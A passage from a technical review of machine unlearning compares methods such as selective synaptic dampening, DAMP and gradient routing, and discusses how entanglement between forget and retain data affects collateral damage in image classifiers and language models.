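Matrices like these arise when the two weights multiply inputs that usually have the same sign on forget photos and opposite signs on retain photos. Raising both weights then changes the unit's total on the forget photos, but the two changes nearly cancel on the retain photos. An importance map keeps only the diagonal of each matrix, so it omits how the two weights' effects combine.

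In the worst case, H_f and H_r are equal. Every change then costs exactly what it forgets, and no choice of direction helps.

A small edit is safe if it changes only weights that the forget set needs and the retain set does not. If a weight's retain importance is zero, changing it does not increase the retain loss in this approximation. The same holds for changing several such weights together, because at a minimum of the loss, a zero on the diagonal of H_r means that the rest of its row and column is also zero. Disjoint importance maps are therefore enough for a small safe edit, but such an edit may also exist when the maps overlap.

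A weight whose retain importance is close to zero is less safe to change than one whose importance is exactly zero. Suppose 100 weights each have a retain importance of 0.01, and we change each by 1. If they act independently, the retain loss rises by 0.5. If they all push the output the same way, it rises by 50. This could be why the noise that Kirkpatrick and colleagues added did so much harm, when it should have had no effect according to the diagonal Fisher.

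### What the gradients add

The two gradients are seldom exactly zero, but at an optimum for all the data they cancel:

(1 − s) g_r + s g_f = 0

where s is the forget set's share of the data. They therefore point in opposite directions, and a tiny step that raises the forget loss along its gradient also lowers the retain loss. Retraining makes use of this. As *Do Influence-Derived Data Perturbations Enable Machine Unlearning?* (2026) shows, the step from the original network to a nearby retrained one is approximately

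d = s / (1 − s) · H_r⁻¹ g_f

Suppose the forget set is a tenth of the data, its gradient is (1, 1), and the two weights have retain importances of 1 and 8 and don't interact. The step is then (0.11, 0.014). Although the gradient is the same for both weights, retraining moves the one that matters less to the retain set eight times as far.

Retraining minimises the retain loss, so this step lowers it. An edit can therefore forget as much as a nearby retrained network does without raising the retain loss, at least on the training data. The loss rises when the edit forgets more than that or moves the weights in a worse direction.

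The gradients stop cancelling once the weights have moved. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Can It Be?*, calculate the least harm that a single step can do. They require a step of length at most R to raise the forget loss by at least Q, using only the gradients. In terms of the angle between g_f and g_r, their theorem says that the retain loss must rise if the angle is below 90° and

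sin(angle) < Q / (R · ‖g_f‖)

The right side is the required rise divided by the largest rise that a step of this length could achieve. A step that must achieve half of the maximum harms the retain set only if the angle is below 30°. For a step that must achieve a tenth, the limit is 5.7°. If the two sets are identical, the angle is zero and damage is unavoidable.

When Chen and colleagues removed photos from a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, the dot product of the gradients rose with each pass, so further forgetting did more damage. They suggest stopping when their condition predicts that damage is unavoidable.

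*Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning* (2026) proves that when the forgetting and retention gradients conflict strongly along a single direction in a weight matrix, any small step along that direction that improves forgetting must harm retention, and vice versa. A forgetting method can still use other directions.

### Which photos the change reaches

The average retain loss can hide a large loss on a few photos or on one class. To predict the effect on individual examples, Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026), in *Loss is Not Behavior*, start with linear regression, where the formulas are exact. If a forget example has inputs x_f and any other example has inputs x_a, the leverage between them is

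k_af = x_aᵀ H_r⁻¹ x_f

Retraining without the forget example changes the output on the other example by k_af times the original model's error on the forget example, divided by the number of training examples n. The formula holds approximately for neural networks if we replace the inputs with the gradients of the outputs.

Suppose x_f is (1, 1) and the retain importances are again 1 and 8. An example with inputs (1, 0) has a leverage of 1, and one with inputs (0, 1) has a leverage of 0.125. Each shares one weight with the forget example, but the retain set provides strong evidence about the right value of w₂, so forgetting hardly changes it.

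Many forgetting methods lower the retain loss and raise the forget loss at the same time, with a factor ρ that sets how much the forget loss counts. They end beyond the retrained reference. With a single forget example, the extra change in an output is

ρ k_af / n · e / (1 − ρ k_ff / n)

where e is the retrained model's error on the forget example and k_ff is that example's leverage on itself, which is high if the example is unlike the retain set. When ρk_ff/n is 0.5, the denominator doubles the change. At 0.9 it multiplies it by ten, and at 1 the method no longer has a stable solution. The same ρ can thus be safe for a typical photo and disastrous for an unusual one.

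Zhao and colleagues tested their approximation by forgetting whole classes and comparing the predicted and actual changes in class scores on 256 retained examples. The correlation was 0.95 on handwritten digits and 0.87 on CIFAR-10, where they trained only a small classifier on fixed features. When they ignored H_r, the correlations fell to 0.59 and 0.74. But the weights in this test were extremely close to those of the retrained network. In Llama-3.2-1B, a version of the leverage score that needs less compute predicted only roughly which retained examples three forgetting methods would disturb most (rank correlations of 0.26 to 0.49). Simpler scores, such as each example's loss, did about as well.

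### Where the approximation fails

All these formulas describe small weight changes. Chen and colleagues ran a version of their method on Llama-2-7B that should have lowered the retain loss at every step, but the loss rose slightly. With smaller steps, it fell as the theory predicts.

Redundancy causes a more serious failure. If recognizing dogs requires only one of two fur units, both units can have a retain importance of zero, just as both score zero when ablated one at a time. Editing them to forget another class then seems harmless, although a large change to both would make the network worse at recognizing dogs. If the redundant units serve the forgotten class instead, small edits appear useless even though a large one would work.

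Zhao and colleagues also found that the result depends on where a method starts. Their predictions hold for solutions that connect smoothly to the retrained network, but a method that starts from the original network can end at a different solution, where the predictions fail. Because practical editing rules often make large changes, researchers can use the theory to help choose which weights to change, but they need tests to find out what the edit did.

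### Selective synaptic dampening

Selective synaptic dampening (SSD) chooses weights by the ratio of their importances. Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023), in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, begin with the simplest possible rule, which sets every weight with a nonzero forget importance to zero. They reject it because most weights have some importance for the forget set, and many of those also matter to the retain set. SSD instead changes weight i only if

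Fᵢ(forget) > α · Fᵢ(all)

where F is the diagonal Fisher, computed on the forget set and on all the training data, and α is a threshold. It multiplies each selected weight by

β = min(λ · Fᵢ(all) / Fᵢ(forget), 1)

With the usual settings, α = 10 and λ = 1, a weight whose ratio is 20 shrinks to a twentieth of its value, while one whose ratio is 9 stays the same. Every selected weight loses at least 90% of its value. SSD needs no further training and can reuse the full dataset's scores for each new request.

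Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) does not change weights that matter to both the forget set and the retain set, however important they are to the forget set. When Foster and colleagues used it to remove the rocket class from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, it changed 1.7% of the weights. In the same test, an older method by Golatkar and colleagues, which adds noise across the whole network, reduced accuracy on the retain set to 1.18%.

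The loss-free variant by Foster and colleagues uses the same two formulas with the label-free importance score. In the tests below, both versions and retraining reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to 0%. The table gives accuracy on the other 99 classes.

| Forgotten class | Original | Retrained | SSD | Loss-free SSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket | 76.27% | 72.83% | 74.54% | 75.67% |
| Mushroom | 76.28% | 72.90% | 75.59% | 76.28% |
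| Sea | 76.23% | 72.83% | 73.56% | 75.43% |

Both versions did better than retraining here, but the comparison makes them look better than they are. A network with one fewer class to learn should not lose more than 3 points on the rest, so the retrained networks had probably not trained as well as the original.

SSD can also make a network forget too much. Foster and colleagues used a version of CIFAR-100 that groups the classes into 20 broader ones, and removed the photos of the sea but kept the other photos with the same broad label. A network retrained without the sea photos still gave the right broad label for 91.47% of them, because it had learned from similar scenes. After SSD, the network labeled 75.35% of them correctly.

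SSD scores each weight separately, so it doesn't account for the effect of changing weights together. In the example with matrices of 1 and ±0.9, both weights have a ratio of 1, so SSD would change neither, even though changing them together would do little damage to the other classes.

### Thresholds and starting networks

The right threshold varies from class to class. With the standard setting, removing the baby class from the CIFAR-100 classifier reduced accuracy on the other classes to 44.05%, compared with 73.10% after retraining. CIFAR-100 also has classes for boys, girls, men and women, which may depend on some of the same weights. But similarity between classes can't fully explain the drop, because a vision transformer kept 88.59% accuracy after the same removal. With lamps, SSD removed too little from the transformer, which still recognised 36.89% of them.

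Foster and colleagues varied the threshold for the loss-free version when removing rockets:

| α | Accuracy on other classes | Accuracy on rockets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.87% | 0% |
| 5 | 74.72% | 0% |
| 10 | 75.67% | 0% |
| 25 | 76.10% | 0% |
| 50 | 76.32% | 71.88% |

Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024), in *Parameter-Tuning-Free Data Entry Error Unlearning with Adaptive Selective Synaptic Dampening*, found that the original SSD worked well for forgetting rockets with α between about 10 and 80. When rockets were part of a broader vehicle class, the range narrowed to between 5 and 25, probably because sharing a label with other vehicles leaves fewer weights that matter only for rockets. The constant λ hardly mattered unless it was exactly zero. This exception is odd because with α = 10 and λ = 0.1, every selected weight already keeps less than 1% of its value.

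To avoid tuning the threshold, Schoepf and colleagues set it so that SSD changes a chosen percentage of the weights, starting with those that have the highest ratios. The percentage is log(1 + 100s), where s is again the forget set's share of the data. They made it grow more slowly than the forget set because they assume that similar photos depend on some of the same weights.

The size of the forget set also limits the useful values of the threshold α. If the forget set is a fraction s of the full dataset, Fᵢ(all) is at least s · Fᵢ(forget), so the ratio Fᵢ(forget)/Fᵢ(all) can't exceed 1/s. For one class, this limit is 100 on CIFAR-100, where the class is 1% of the data, and 10 on CIFAR-10, where it is 10%. The rule with α = 10 would therefore select no weights on CIFAR-10.

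The original code does not stay within this limit, because it uses a batched Fisher, which averages gradients before squaring them. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Multiple Training Seeds for Evaluating Machine Unlearning*, point out that this biases the scores and makes them depend on how the photos are grouped into batches. The bias probably raises the ratio, because a batch from the full dataset mixes many classes, whose gradients partly cancel, while a batch from the forget set contains only one class. The bias matters more in SSD than in methods that protect whole tasks, because SSD divides one score by another and the bias affects them unequally.

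Lanyon and colleagues corrected the code and tested both versions on 75 ResNet-18 networks per dataset, which differed only in their random training seed. They removed whole classes from CIFAR-100 and its 20-class version. With the original code, the standard deviation of retain-set accuracy across networks was typically about 11 points. Testing SSD on a single network, as Foster and colleagues did, can therefore be misleading.

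After the correction, accuracy on the retain set still varied by about 10 points, and accuracy on the forgotten class varied by about 21 points instead of 0.3. Lanyon and colleagues had kept the old threshold, so the corrected ratios probably selected too few weights in some networks. With the corrected loss-free version, accuracy on the forgotten class was the same for every seed, and accuracy on the retain set varied by only about 0.25 points. But for subclasses, this version's accuracy on the forgotten photos varied by about 7 points.

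### Removing what other classes cannot explain

DAMP, which Hatami and colleagues introduced in April 2026, changes combinations of weights instead of choosing weights singly. It divides the network into five stages and edits the weights that receive each stage's activations:

1. Average the activations for each class.
2. Find the combination of the retained classes' averages that comes closest to the forgotten class's average μ, and subtract it from μ. Scale what is left to length 1 and call it q.
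3. Change the next layer's weights W to W − α(Wq)qᵀ, so that they respond less to q.

The strength α is (2a − 1) · ℓ/5, where ℓ is the stage number and a is the accuracy of a linear probe that distinguishes the forgotten class from the rest. Early stages, whose features many classes share, therefore change less.

The toy network shows how this protects shared features. Its cat average is (1, 0, 0), its dog average is (1, 1, 0) and its truck average is (0, 1, 1). The combination of the other two that comes closest to the cat average is two-thirds of the dog average minus one-third of the truck average, which leaves a remainder along (1, −1, 1). The table gives the probability of the correct class after removing either the whole cat average or only this remainder from the last layer, with α = 1.

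| Photo | Intact | Whole cat average removed | Remainder removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| Dog | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| Truck | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Removing the whole average is the same as switching off the fur unit, which makes the network worse at recognizing dogs. Removing the remainder also changes the weights from the fur unit, but it changes the weights from the other units to compensate, so the typical dog and truck photos get exactly the same scores as before. The cat photo ends in a tie between "cat" and "dog", because the edit keeps whatever cats share with dogs and trucks.

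In tests on real classifiers, DAMP reduced accuracy on a forgotten class to 0%. Hatami and colleagues removed five classes one at a time, and the table shows accuracy on the retained classes, averaged over the five removals. CNN-5 is a small network with five layers of filters.

| Network and data | Original | Retrained | SSD | DAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-5, CIFAR-100 | 67.53% | 67.86% | 66.18% | 67.35% |
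| CNN-5, Tiny ImageNet | 54.92% | 54.85% | 54.80% | 50.38% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 84.80% | 85.96% | 65.11% | 86.20% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 59.65% | 59.05% | 31.90% | 59.34% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 53.44% | 53.12% | 25.51% | 52.80% |

The poor results for SSD on ResNet-18 are weak evidence of how well the original method works, because Hatami and colleagues used a different shrinking formula, w / (1 + λ · ratio), and a standard threshold of 25. They adjusted the settings for some datasets but do not report how thoroughly they searched.

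DAMP's weakest results were on Tiny ImageNet with CNN-5. When Hatami and colleagues removed ten classes at once, accuracy on the rest fell to 34.68%, compared with 54.69% after retraining. This may be because the last layer of CNN-5 has too few dimensions. It receives only 128 activations, and the averages of 190 or 199 retained classes can fill all 128 dimensions. A combination of those averages can then reproduce any forgotten class, leaving only rounding error. DAMP stayed close to retraining on CIFAR-100, which has at most 99 retained classes, and with ResNet-18, which has 512 activations in its last layer.

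Protecting the averages does not protect every photo, since a retained photo can differ from its class's average along q. Averages can also miss part of the forgotten class, because activations with opposite signs cancel, as the gradients for white and black cats did. Hatami and colleagues acknowledge that classes with several distinct clusters may need more than one direction.

They also raised α by hand in some experiments, adding 3 to every value for a vision transformer on Tiny ImageNet. An α of 1 removes the response to q, but an α of 3 reverses it and doubles its size, so the edited layer in that experiment still responded to q.

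Hatami and colleagues used DAMP to remove nine CIFAR-10 classes from CNN-5 one after another, and accuracy on the remaining classes stayed within about 1 percentage point of retraining throughout. SSD eventually stopped working in the same test. In the sixth round, the network still recognised 94.1% of the dogs it was supposed to forget, and its accuracy on the remaining classes was 77.8%, compared with 97.0% after retraining. Foster and colleagues had expected a limit like this because SSD never repairs the damage from earlier edits.

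### Removing a few filters

Shah and colleagues make an even simpler edit with component attribution. They use the scores from their random ablations to find filters that help one class more than others, then set the highest-scoring ones to zero. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, removing eight of the 22,720 filters reduced accuracy on chain-link fences from 66% to 20%. Overall accuracy hardly changed, and no other class showed a similar loss.

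The edit also worked on images unlike the training photos. Accuracy on sketches of chain-link fences fell from 54.9% to 27.5%, while accuracy on sketches of all classes stayed at 24.5%.

A filter that helps all classes equally scores near zero, so this method usually leaves it in place. But the score depends on the difference between a filter's effect on the class to be forgotten and its effect on the others, whereas SSD uses a ratio. A filter that adds 4 to the margin for fences and 2 for other classes can therefore score higher than one that adds 1 for fences and nothing for the rest, even though removing the first filter does more harm to the other classes. Shah and colleagues limit this risk by removing very few filters and checking accuracy on every class.

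Setting a whole filter to zero also leaves no way to compensate elsewhere, whereas DAMP can compensate because it changes several weights together. The network still recognised a fifth of the fences, far above the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes. Shah and colleagues did not compare it with a network retrained without fences. They do not expect ablation to be the most effective way to edit a network, and suggest combining their scores with methods that adjust the weights.

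## Whether more entanglement causes more damage

SSD and DAMP limit damage by leaving alone what the forget set shares with the rest of the data. Entanglement is the degree to which forget and retain examples share structure inside the network. When it is high, these methods can safely change less, so we would expect forgetting to do more damage. Most tests of this compare different forget sets or forgetting methods, but a study from September 2026 compares different networks.

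### Forget sets with more and less entanglement

Zhao and colleagues proposed an entanglement score in their 2024 paper on what makes unlearning hard. They record the activations that enter the last layer for every training photo and compute

entanglement score = (V_r + V_f) / (½(‖μ_r − μ‖² + ‖μ_f − μ‖²))

Here μ_r, μ_f and μ are the average activations of the retain set, the forget set and all the photos. V_r and V_f are the average squared distances of the retain photos from μ_r and of the forget photos from μ_f. The score is high when each set is widely spread and the two sets' averages are close together.

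Suppose the layer has only one activation, with values of −3 and −1 for two retain photos and 1 and 3 for two forget photos. Each set has a spread of 1, and each centre is 2 away from the overall average of zero, so the score is (1 + 1) / 2² = 0.5. If the centres moved to −0.5 and 0.5 and the spreads stayed the same, the score would be (1 + 1) / 0.5² = 8.

To get different scores, Zhao and colleagues ranked all the training photos by distance from the overall average. The 3,000 most distant photos formed the low-entanglement forget set, and groups of 3,000 from further down the list formed the other two.

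| Entanglement | Score, CIFAR-10 | Average memorization, CIFAR-10 | Score, CIFAR-100 | Average memorization, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 310 | 0.08 | 964 | 0.16 |
| Medium | 1,077 | 0.13 | 2,831 | 0.22 |
| High | 1,612 | 0.39 | 3,877 | 0.32 |

They then applied existing forgetting methods and compared the results with the retrained reference:

success = (1 − d_forget) · (1 − d_retain) · (1 − d_test)

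Each d is the difference in accuracy between the treated and the retrained network on one set of photos. Every method did worse on the high-entanglement forget set than on the low-entanglement one. SalUn and random-label training without a mask did especially badly. Zhao and colleagues suggest that when these methods force a forget photo into a wrong class, retain photos with similar activations move into that class too.

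However, the network had also memorized the more entangled forget sets more strongly, and memorized photos are harder to forget with most methods. A photo's memorization score is the share of networks trained with the photo that classify it correctly, minus the share among networks trained without it. Memorization can't explain the poor results of SalUn and random labels, because those two methods did better on more memorized photos.

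A high entanglement score doesn't always make forgetting hard, either. When Zhao and colleagues chose the 3,000 least memorized CIFAR-10 photos, their score was 21,134, 13 times that of the "high" set in the table. Most methods handled these photos easily, because a network retrained without them still classifies them correctly and there is almost nothing to remove.

None of these forget sets is a class. If the ten CIFAR-10 classes formed tight clusters at equal distances from each other, the score for forgetting any one of them would be about 2. The experiment is therefore better evidence about forgetting scattered photos than about forgetting a class.

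### Damage to similar classes

Forgetting a class may mainly damage a few related classes, and an average over the whole retain set can hide this damage. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore measured related classes separately in *Machine Unlearning Under Retain-Forget Entanglement*. They took a ResNet-18 that sorts CIFAR-100 photos into 20 broad categories and made it forget aquarium fish, which share the "fish" category with four other kinds of fish. The table gives accuracy on new photos.

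| Method | Aquarium fish | Four other kinds of fish | Other 95 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 90.00% | 80.00% | 85.33% |
| Gradient ascent | 56.00% | 59.00% | 80.57% |
| SSD | 33.00% | 39.25% | 67.23% |
| SCRUB | 7.00% | 54.75% | 75.42% |
| SalUn | 3.00% | 34.90% | 71.78% |
| DELETE | 0.67% | 2.83% | 82.09% |
| Two-stage method | 2.33% | 78.17% | 81.10% |

DELETE, a recent method for forgetting whole classes, lowered average accuracy on the 99 retained classes by only about 6 points, but afterwards the network recognised almost none of the other fish.

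All five kinds of fish have the same label, so a network could fail on all of them because it stopped answering "fish", not because they share internal structure. Cheng and colleagues also aimed for the lowest possible accuracy on aquarium fish, which goes further than retraining. A network that had never seen an aquarium fish might still put most of them in the right category, as Foster and colleagues found with photos of the sea.

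The two-stage method in the last row is the paper's own. It first raises the loss on the aquarium fish while holding the loss on the 95 unrelated classes at its original value. It then trains on the other fish, but removes from each step the part that would change the loss on the aquarium fish or the unrelated classes.

Holding the average loss on the aquarium fish steady is not enough. Suppose two of these photos each have a loss of 4. If further training changes the losses to 0 and 8, the average is still 4, but the network recognises one of the photos again. Cheng and colleagues therefore sort the losses from before and after the change, and penalise the average squared difference between the two lists:

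W² = (1/N) Σₙ (aₙ − bₙ)²

In this example W² is 16. Without the penalty, accuracy on new photos of aquarium fish rose to 14.33%.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that their method avoids the trade-off between forgetting and retention. It preserved accuracy on the other fish classes, so the heavy losses under the other methods were avoidable. But accuracy on the 95 unrelated classes fell by about 4 points, and the method did less well on a harder test with celebrity faces. The network still classified 25.48% of the forgotten faces correctly, and accuracy on closely related faces fell from 89.93% to 75.05%. The classes at risk must also be identified in advance, because the method trains on them directly.

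Forgetting one class can reduce accuracy on similar classes, even if they have separate labels. Ahmed, Ahsan and Zaheer (2026), in *Cross-Domain Generalization in Machine Unlearning via Label-Conditioned Energy Magnitude Regularization*, trained a classifier on 26 kinds of object, shown in photos, sketches, clip art and paintings. They then made it forget sketches of one kind. Accuracy always fell most on the retained class that a separate image model rated as looking most like the forgotten one.

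| Forgotten | Most similar class | Similarity | Loss of accuracy on that class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | Lion | 0.55 | 75% |
| Scissors | Pliers | 0.78 | 46% |
| Lion | Tiger | 0.56 | 9% |

Similarity predicts which class will be damaged but not how badly. The similarity between lions and tigers is the same in both directions, but forgetting one of them did eight times as much damage to the other as the reverse.

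The spread was partly intentional, because the training loss included a term that extends forgetting to similar images. When Ahmed and colleagues switched this term off and removed tigers, the correlation between a class's similarity to tigers and its loss of accuracy fell from 0.76 to 0.63. The term therefore doesn't explain all of the spread, although most of the correlation came from the class most similar to tigers.

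Removing each CIFAR-10 class in turn, without the extra term, reduced accuracy on that class to zero, while the other nine classes kept 98.5% of their accuracy on average. Removing cats raised average accuracy on the remaining classes from 71.0% to 72.5%, perhaps because the network no longer mistook dogs for cats.

### Facts with many connections

Facts have no obvious visual similarity, so Shah, Hu and Le (2026), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, measured how closely they are connected in text. They linked names that appear together in the Harry Potter books, and did the same for Wikipedia articles about US senators. A question's score is

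score = Σₙ (times name n appears in the question) × 0.85^(links from n to the nearest central name)

A question that mentions one central character, and another who is two links away from any central character, scores 1 + 0.85² = 1.72.

Shah and colleagues tested four language models with 2.7 to 13 billion weights. Before the models were trained to forget, they were more likely to answer a question correctly if its score was high, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.51. After gradient ascent on the facts, with a penalty for changing other answers, the correlations became negative, at −0.14 to −0.25, so the best-connected facts were now the most likely to be lost. After a second method, which trains the model to give generic answers instead, the correlations were weaker than before forgetting but still positive, at 0.16 to 0.33.

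Shah and colleagues suggest that well-connected facts share weights with many other facts in the forget set, so gradient ascent changes those weights repeatedly. This fits the finding that the TOFU answers that were easy to forget had circuits with many connections in common. Sharing within the forget set may make forgetting easier, even if sharing with the retain set makes forgetting more harmful. The experiment measures only the loss of the facts to be forgotten, not collateral damage.

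To test whether connectedness causes the effect, Shah and colleagues reworded questions to raise or lower their scores. Recall changed as the correlations predict. But a question that names more characters also gives the model more clues, and rewording a question doesn't change the weights.

One of their results also conflicts with the negative correlation. Questions phrased as requests from an authority had the highest scores on average. After gradient ascent, all four models answered these questions correctly more often than plain ones, on both subjects.

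### Why these tests do not isolate the network

The damage from forgetting depends on the network, the data and the forgetting method. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) points out that earlier studies of entanglement kept the network fixed and varied either the data or the forgetting method.

Changing the forget set also changes things other than entanglement. The sets that Zhao and colleagues chose differed in memorization, and photos of tigers and lions may differ in how hard they are to classify. Cheng and colleagues compared methods on the same forget set, which shows that some methods do much less damage than others, but not how much damage the network's structure causes.

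A cleaner test would apply the same forgetting method to the same data in networks that differ only in how much the two sets share. This requires a way to control the sharing during training.

### Controlling which weights learn from which data

Gradient routing, a technique that LACUNA also builds on, provides such control. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, change how the gradient travels back through the network during training. At chosen points they multiply it by a mask m that depends on the training example. A mask of 1 lets the gradient through, and a mask of 0 blocks it, so the example can't change the weights behind that point by this route. The activation a becomes

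m · a + (1 − m) · stop(a)

where stop(a) has the same value as a but passes no gradient back. The two parts always add up to a, so the mask affects what the network learns from the example but not its prediction.

Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and reconstruct them. The digits 0 to 4 could train only the first half of these numbers, and the digits 5 to 9 only the second. They also penalised large values to encourage the halves to specialise. A new decoder that received only the second half could reconstruct the digits 5 to 9, but it produced almost the same blur for every digit from 0 to 4. Leaving digits out of the training data does not achieve this, since a network trained on only five of the digits still compressed the other five well enough to reconstruct them.

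Blocking gradients does not stop other data from using the reserved part. In a language model with 0.7 billion weights, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words related to virology to 80 hidden units in each of eight layers. Switching these units off raised the loss by 1.69 on virology texts and by 1.94 on ordinary text. The model depended on the units for all text, and needed brief further training to recover.

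Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, address this problem with selective gradient masking (SGTM). They trained a language model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and reserved a small part of it for biology. In each layer, this part consists of one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units in the MLP. Training follows different rules for different articles:

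| Articles | Weights used for the prediction | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | All | Reserved weights only |
| A random 10% of the others | All except the reserved weights | All except the reserved weights |
| The remaining 90% of the others | All | All |

As in SalUn, a mask determines which weights change, but here the mask depends on the article and applies during the model's initial training. The rule in the table's second row prevents the dependence that Cloud and colleagues saw, because it trains the rest of the model to work without the reserved weights.

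After training, Shilov and colleagues set the reserved weights to zero. At any given level of performance on other subjects, the model was worse at biology than one trained without the biology articles. This is possible because articles on medicine or chemistry also contain some biology. The reserved weights help to predict those passages, so the other weights learn less from them. Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption.

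SGTM reduced general performance slightly, by about as much as a 5% cut in training compute would. The removal was also fairly durable, as the model needed 350 steps of retraining to recover its biology knowledge, compared with 50 after the forgetting method RMU.

### Six networks with different degrees of separation

Wybitul and colleagues trained six models of the same size on the same Wikipedia data, using SGTM for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the training steps. They then applied ordinary forgetting methods to the whole model instead of switching off the reserved weights. These methods had no information about which weights had been reserved.

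Wybitul and colleagues put the SGTM steps at the end because scattering them through training would have let absorption separate biology strongly even in the models with few such steps.

To measure the separation, they averaged each article's activations in the last layer and scaled the result to length 1. They then compared the biology articles with the rest in three ways:

- The entanglement score is the one that Zhao and colleagues introduced.
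- Maximum mean discrepancy compares how similar articles are within each group and across the two groups. It is the average similarity within one group, plus the average within the other, minus twice the average across them.
- Sliced Wasserstein distance projects both groups onto 512 random directions and compares the sorted positions along each, much as Cheng and colleagues compare sorted losses.

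All three measures showed more separation in models with more SGTM, with the largest change between 40% and 60%. As a control, Wybitul and colleagues compared articles on subjects close to biology, such as medicine and chemistry, with articles on unrelated subjects. SGTM treats these two groups alike. They also moved apart, but only a quarter to a third as much.

They made every model forget biology with three methods. Weighted gradient ascent (WGA) raises the loss on biology articles, especially for words the model predicts confidently, and lowers it on the retain set. RMU, which scrambles the activations for the forget set, also holds those for the retain set in place and changes MLP weights in only three layers. Weight divergence regularization (WDR) never uses the biology articles. It trains on the retain set while pushing all the weights away from their original values:

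loss = retain loss − λ · √(average squared change in the weights)

Wybitul and colleagues compared the models at the point where the biology loss had risen by 0.4, which means the typical probability of the correct token had fallen by about a third. By then, the retain loss had risen more in the model trained without SGTM than in the most separated models, and the table shows by how much.

| Method | Rise in retain loss without SGTM, relative to the most separated models | Pattern across the six models |
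|---|---|---|
| WGA | About 4 times | Two groups: up to 40% SGTM, and 60% or more |
| RMU | About 4 times | As expected, except that the 20% model did as well as the most separated ones |
| WDR | About 1.3 times | In the expected order, but the error bars overlap |

The result for WGA is the clearest. The fourfold difference for RMU is between very small amounts, since RMU did about a hundredth as much damage to the retain set as WDR. The weak effect for WDR is less surprising because WDR pushes weights away from their old values whether or not they matter to biology, so it can't benefit much from a separation between biology and the rest.

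The pattern for related subjects was similar but less consistent. None of the methods trained on articles about these subjects, so nothing protected them directly. With WGA, the model without SGTM again suffered about four times as much damage as the most separated models. The models were also in the expected order with WDR, though the error bars overlapped, and there was no clear order with RMU.

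The experiment doesn't establish that damage increases smoothly with entanglement. The models fall into two groups of three, both in their measured separation and in their results with WGA. Wybitul and colleagues also trained only one model for each amount of SGTM. They repeated each forgetting run with five random seeds, but this does not show how much the results would vary if they trained the models again. Lanyon and colleagues found large differences of this kind when they tested SSD on many image classifiers.

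The most difficult problem is that SGTM may affect properties other than entanglement, as Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge. Its design makes two such effects likely. It concentrates biology knowledge in the reserved weights, so the models differ in where that knowledge is stored. It also trains the rest of the model to work when those weights are zero. A forgetting method that mainly changes the reserved weights would therefore harm performance on the retain set less, even if the last-layer activations were as mixed as before.

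The measures of separation can't settle this because they describe activations, not weights. SGTM probably also reduced common dependence, in which performance on biology and the retain set relies on the same weights, but Wybitul and colleagues did not compute importance maps to check. Comparing such maps for the two sets in all six models would show whether damage follows overlap in weights more closely than overlap in activations.

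The models also had different losses before forgetting began, so a rise of 0.4 may not mean that each lost the same amount of knowledge. Another useful control would be a model trained with SGTM on a random selection of articles instead of biology. If that model also lost little when it forgot biology, the cause would be the unusual training rather than the separation of biology from other subjects.

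Despite these doubts, this is the most direct evidence so far that a network's internal structure affects collateral damage, because the data and the forgetting methods were the same for every model. It doesn't show that structure determines whether forgetting is possible, since the model trained without SGTM reached the same rise in biology loss with all three methods.

### Separation in larger models

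Training can also separate knowledge in larger models. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) introduces GRAM, a successor to SGTM that adds a small module of extra hidden units to every layer for each sensitive subject. When the model learns from text on a sensitive subject, that subject's module always changes, but the general weights change less often or not at all. For general text, training occasionally switches on a random module so that the model works well with or without the modules.

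One such model, with 800 million weights, had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialist code. By deleting different modules, Roland and colleagues could approximate five models that had each been trained on a different selection of these subjects. General performance stayed close to that of a model trained on everything. They also tested models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, comparing each with a model of the same size trained on all the data. By this comparison, removing virology set larger models back further, though they were still better at virology in absolute terms than smaller ones.

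GRAM doesn't show how entangled these subjects would be after ordinary training, because it keeps them apart from the start. The tests also measured how well the models predict text, not how well they perform real tasks. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, warns that some dangerous capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly. Cloud and colleagues also accept that removing a capability may necessarily harm others entangled with it, and claim only that gradient routing could make the trade-off less severe.

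## A proved limit on erasing overlapping concepts in image generators

Wybitul and colleagues' experiments suggest that a network's structure affects how much damage forgetting does, but not that some damage is unavoidable. In *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) set out to prove that some damage is unavoidable in models that draw pictures from written prompts. Their main example is Stable Diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it in steps. A text encoder turns the prompt into numbers, and cross-attention layers use these numbers to guide each step.

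Erasing a concept from an image generator can fail in two ways. Suppose a developer wants the model to stop drawing horses. A cautious method may block the word "horse" but leave the model able to draw one when the prompt mentions only a jockey at a racetrack. A more aggressive method may remove those horses too, but ruin pictures of donkeys. Wang and colleagues argue that both failures happen because the concepts of horse and donkey overlap inside the network.

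### Measuring the overlap

They choose one cross-attention layer and one denoising step, and average the activations there into a single vector for each prompt. The activation region of a concept contains the vectors of all prompts whose pictures show it, plus every point within a distance r of them. The entanglement coefficient is

κ = (volume of the target's region that other concepts also occupy) / (volume of the target's region)

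It is 0 if the target shares no space and 1 if it shares all of it.

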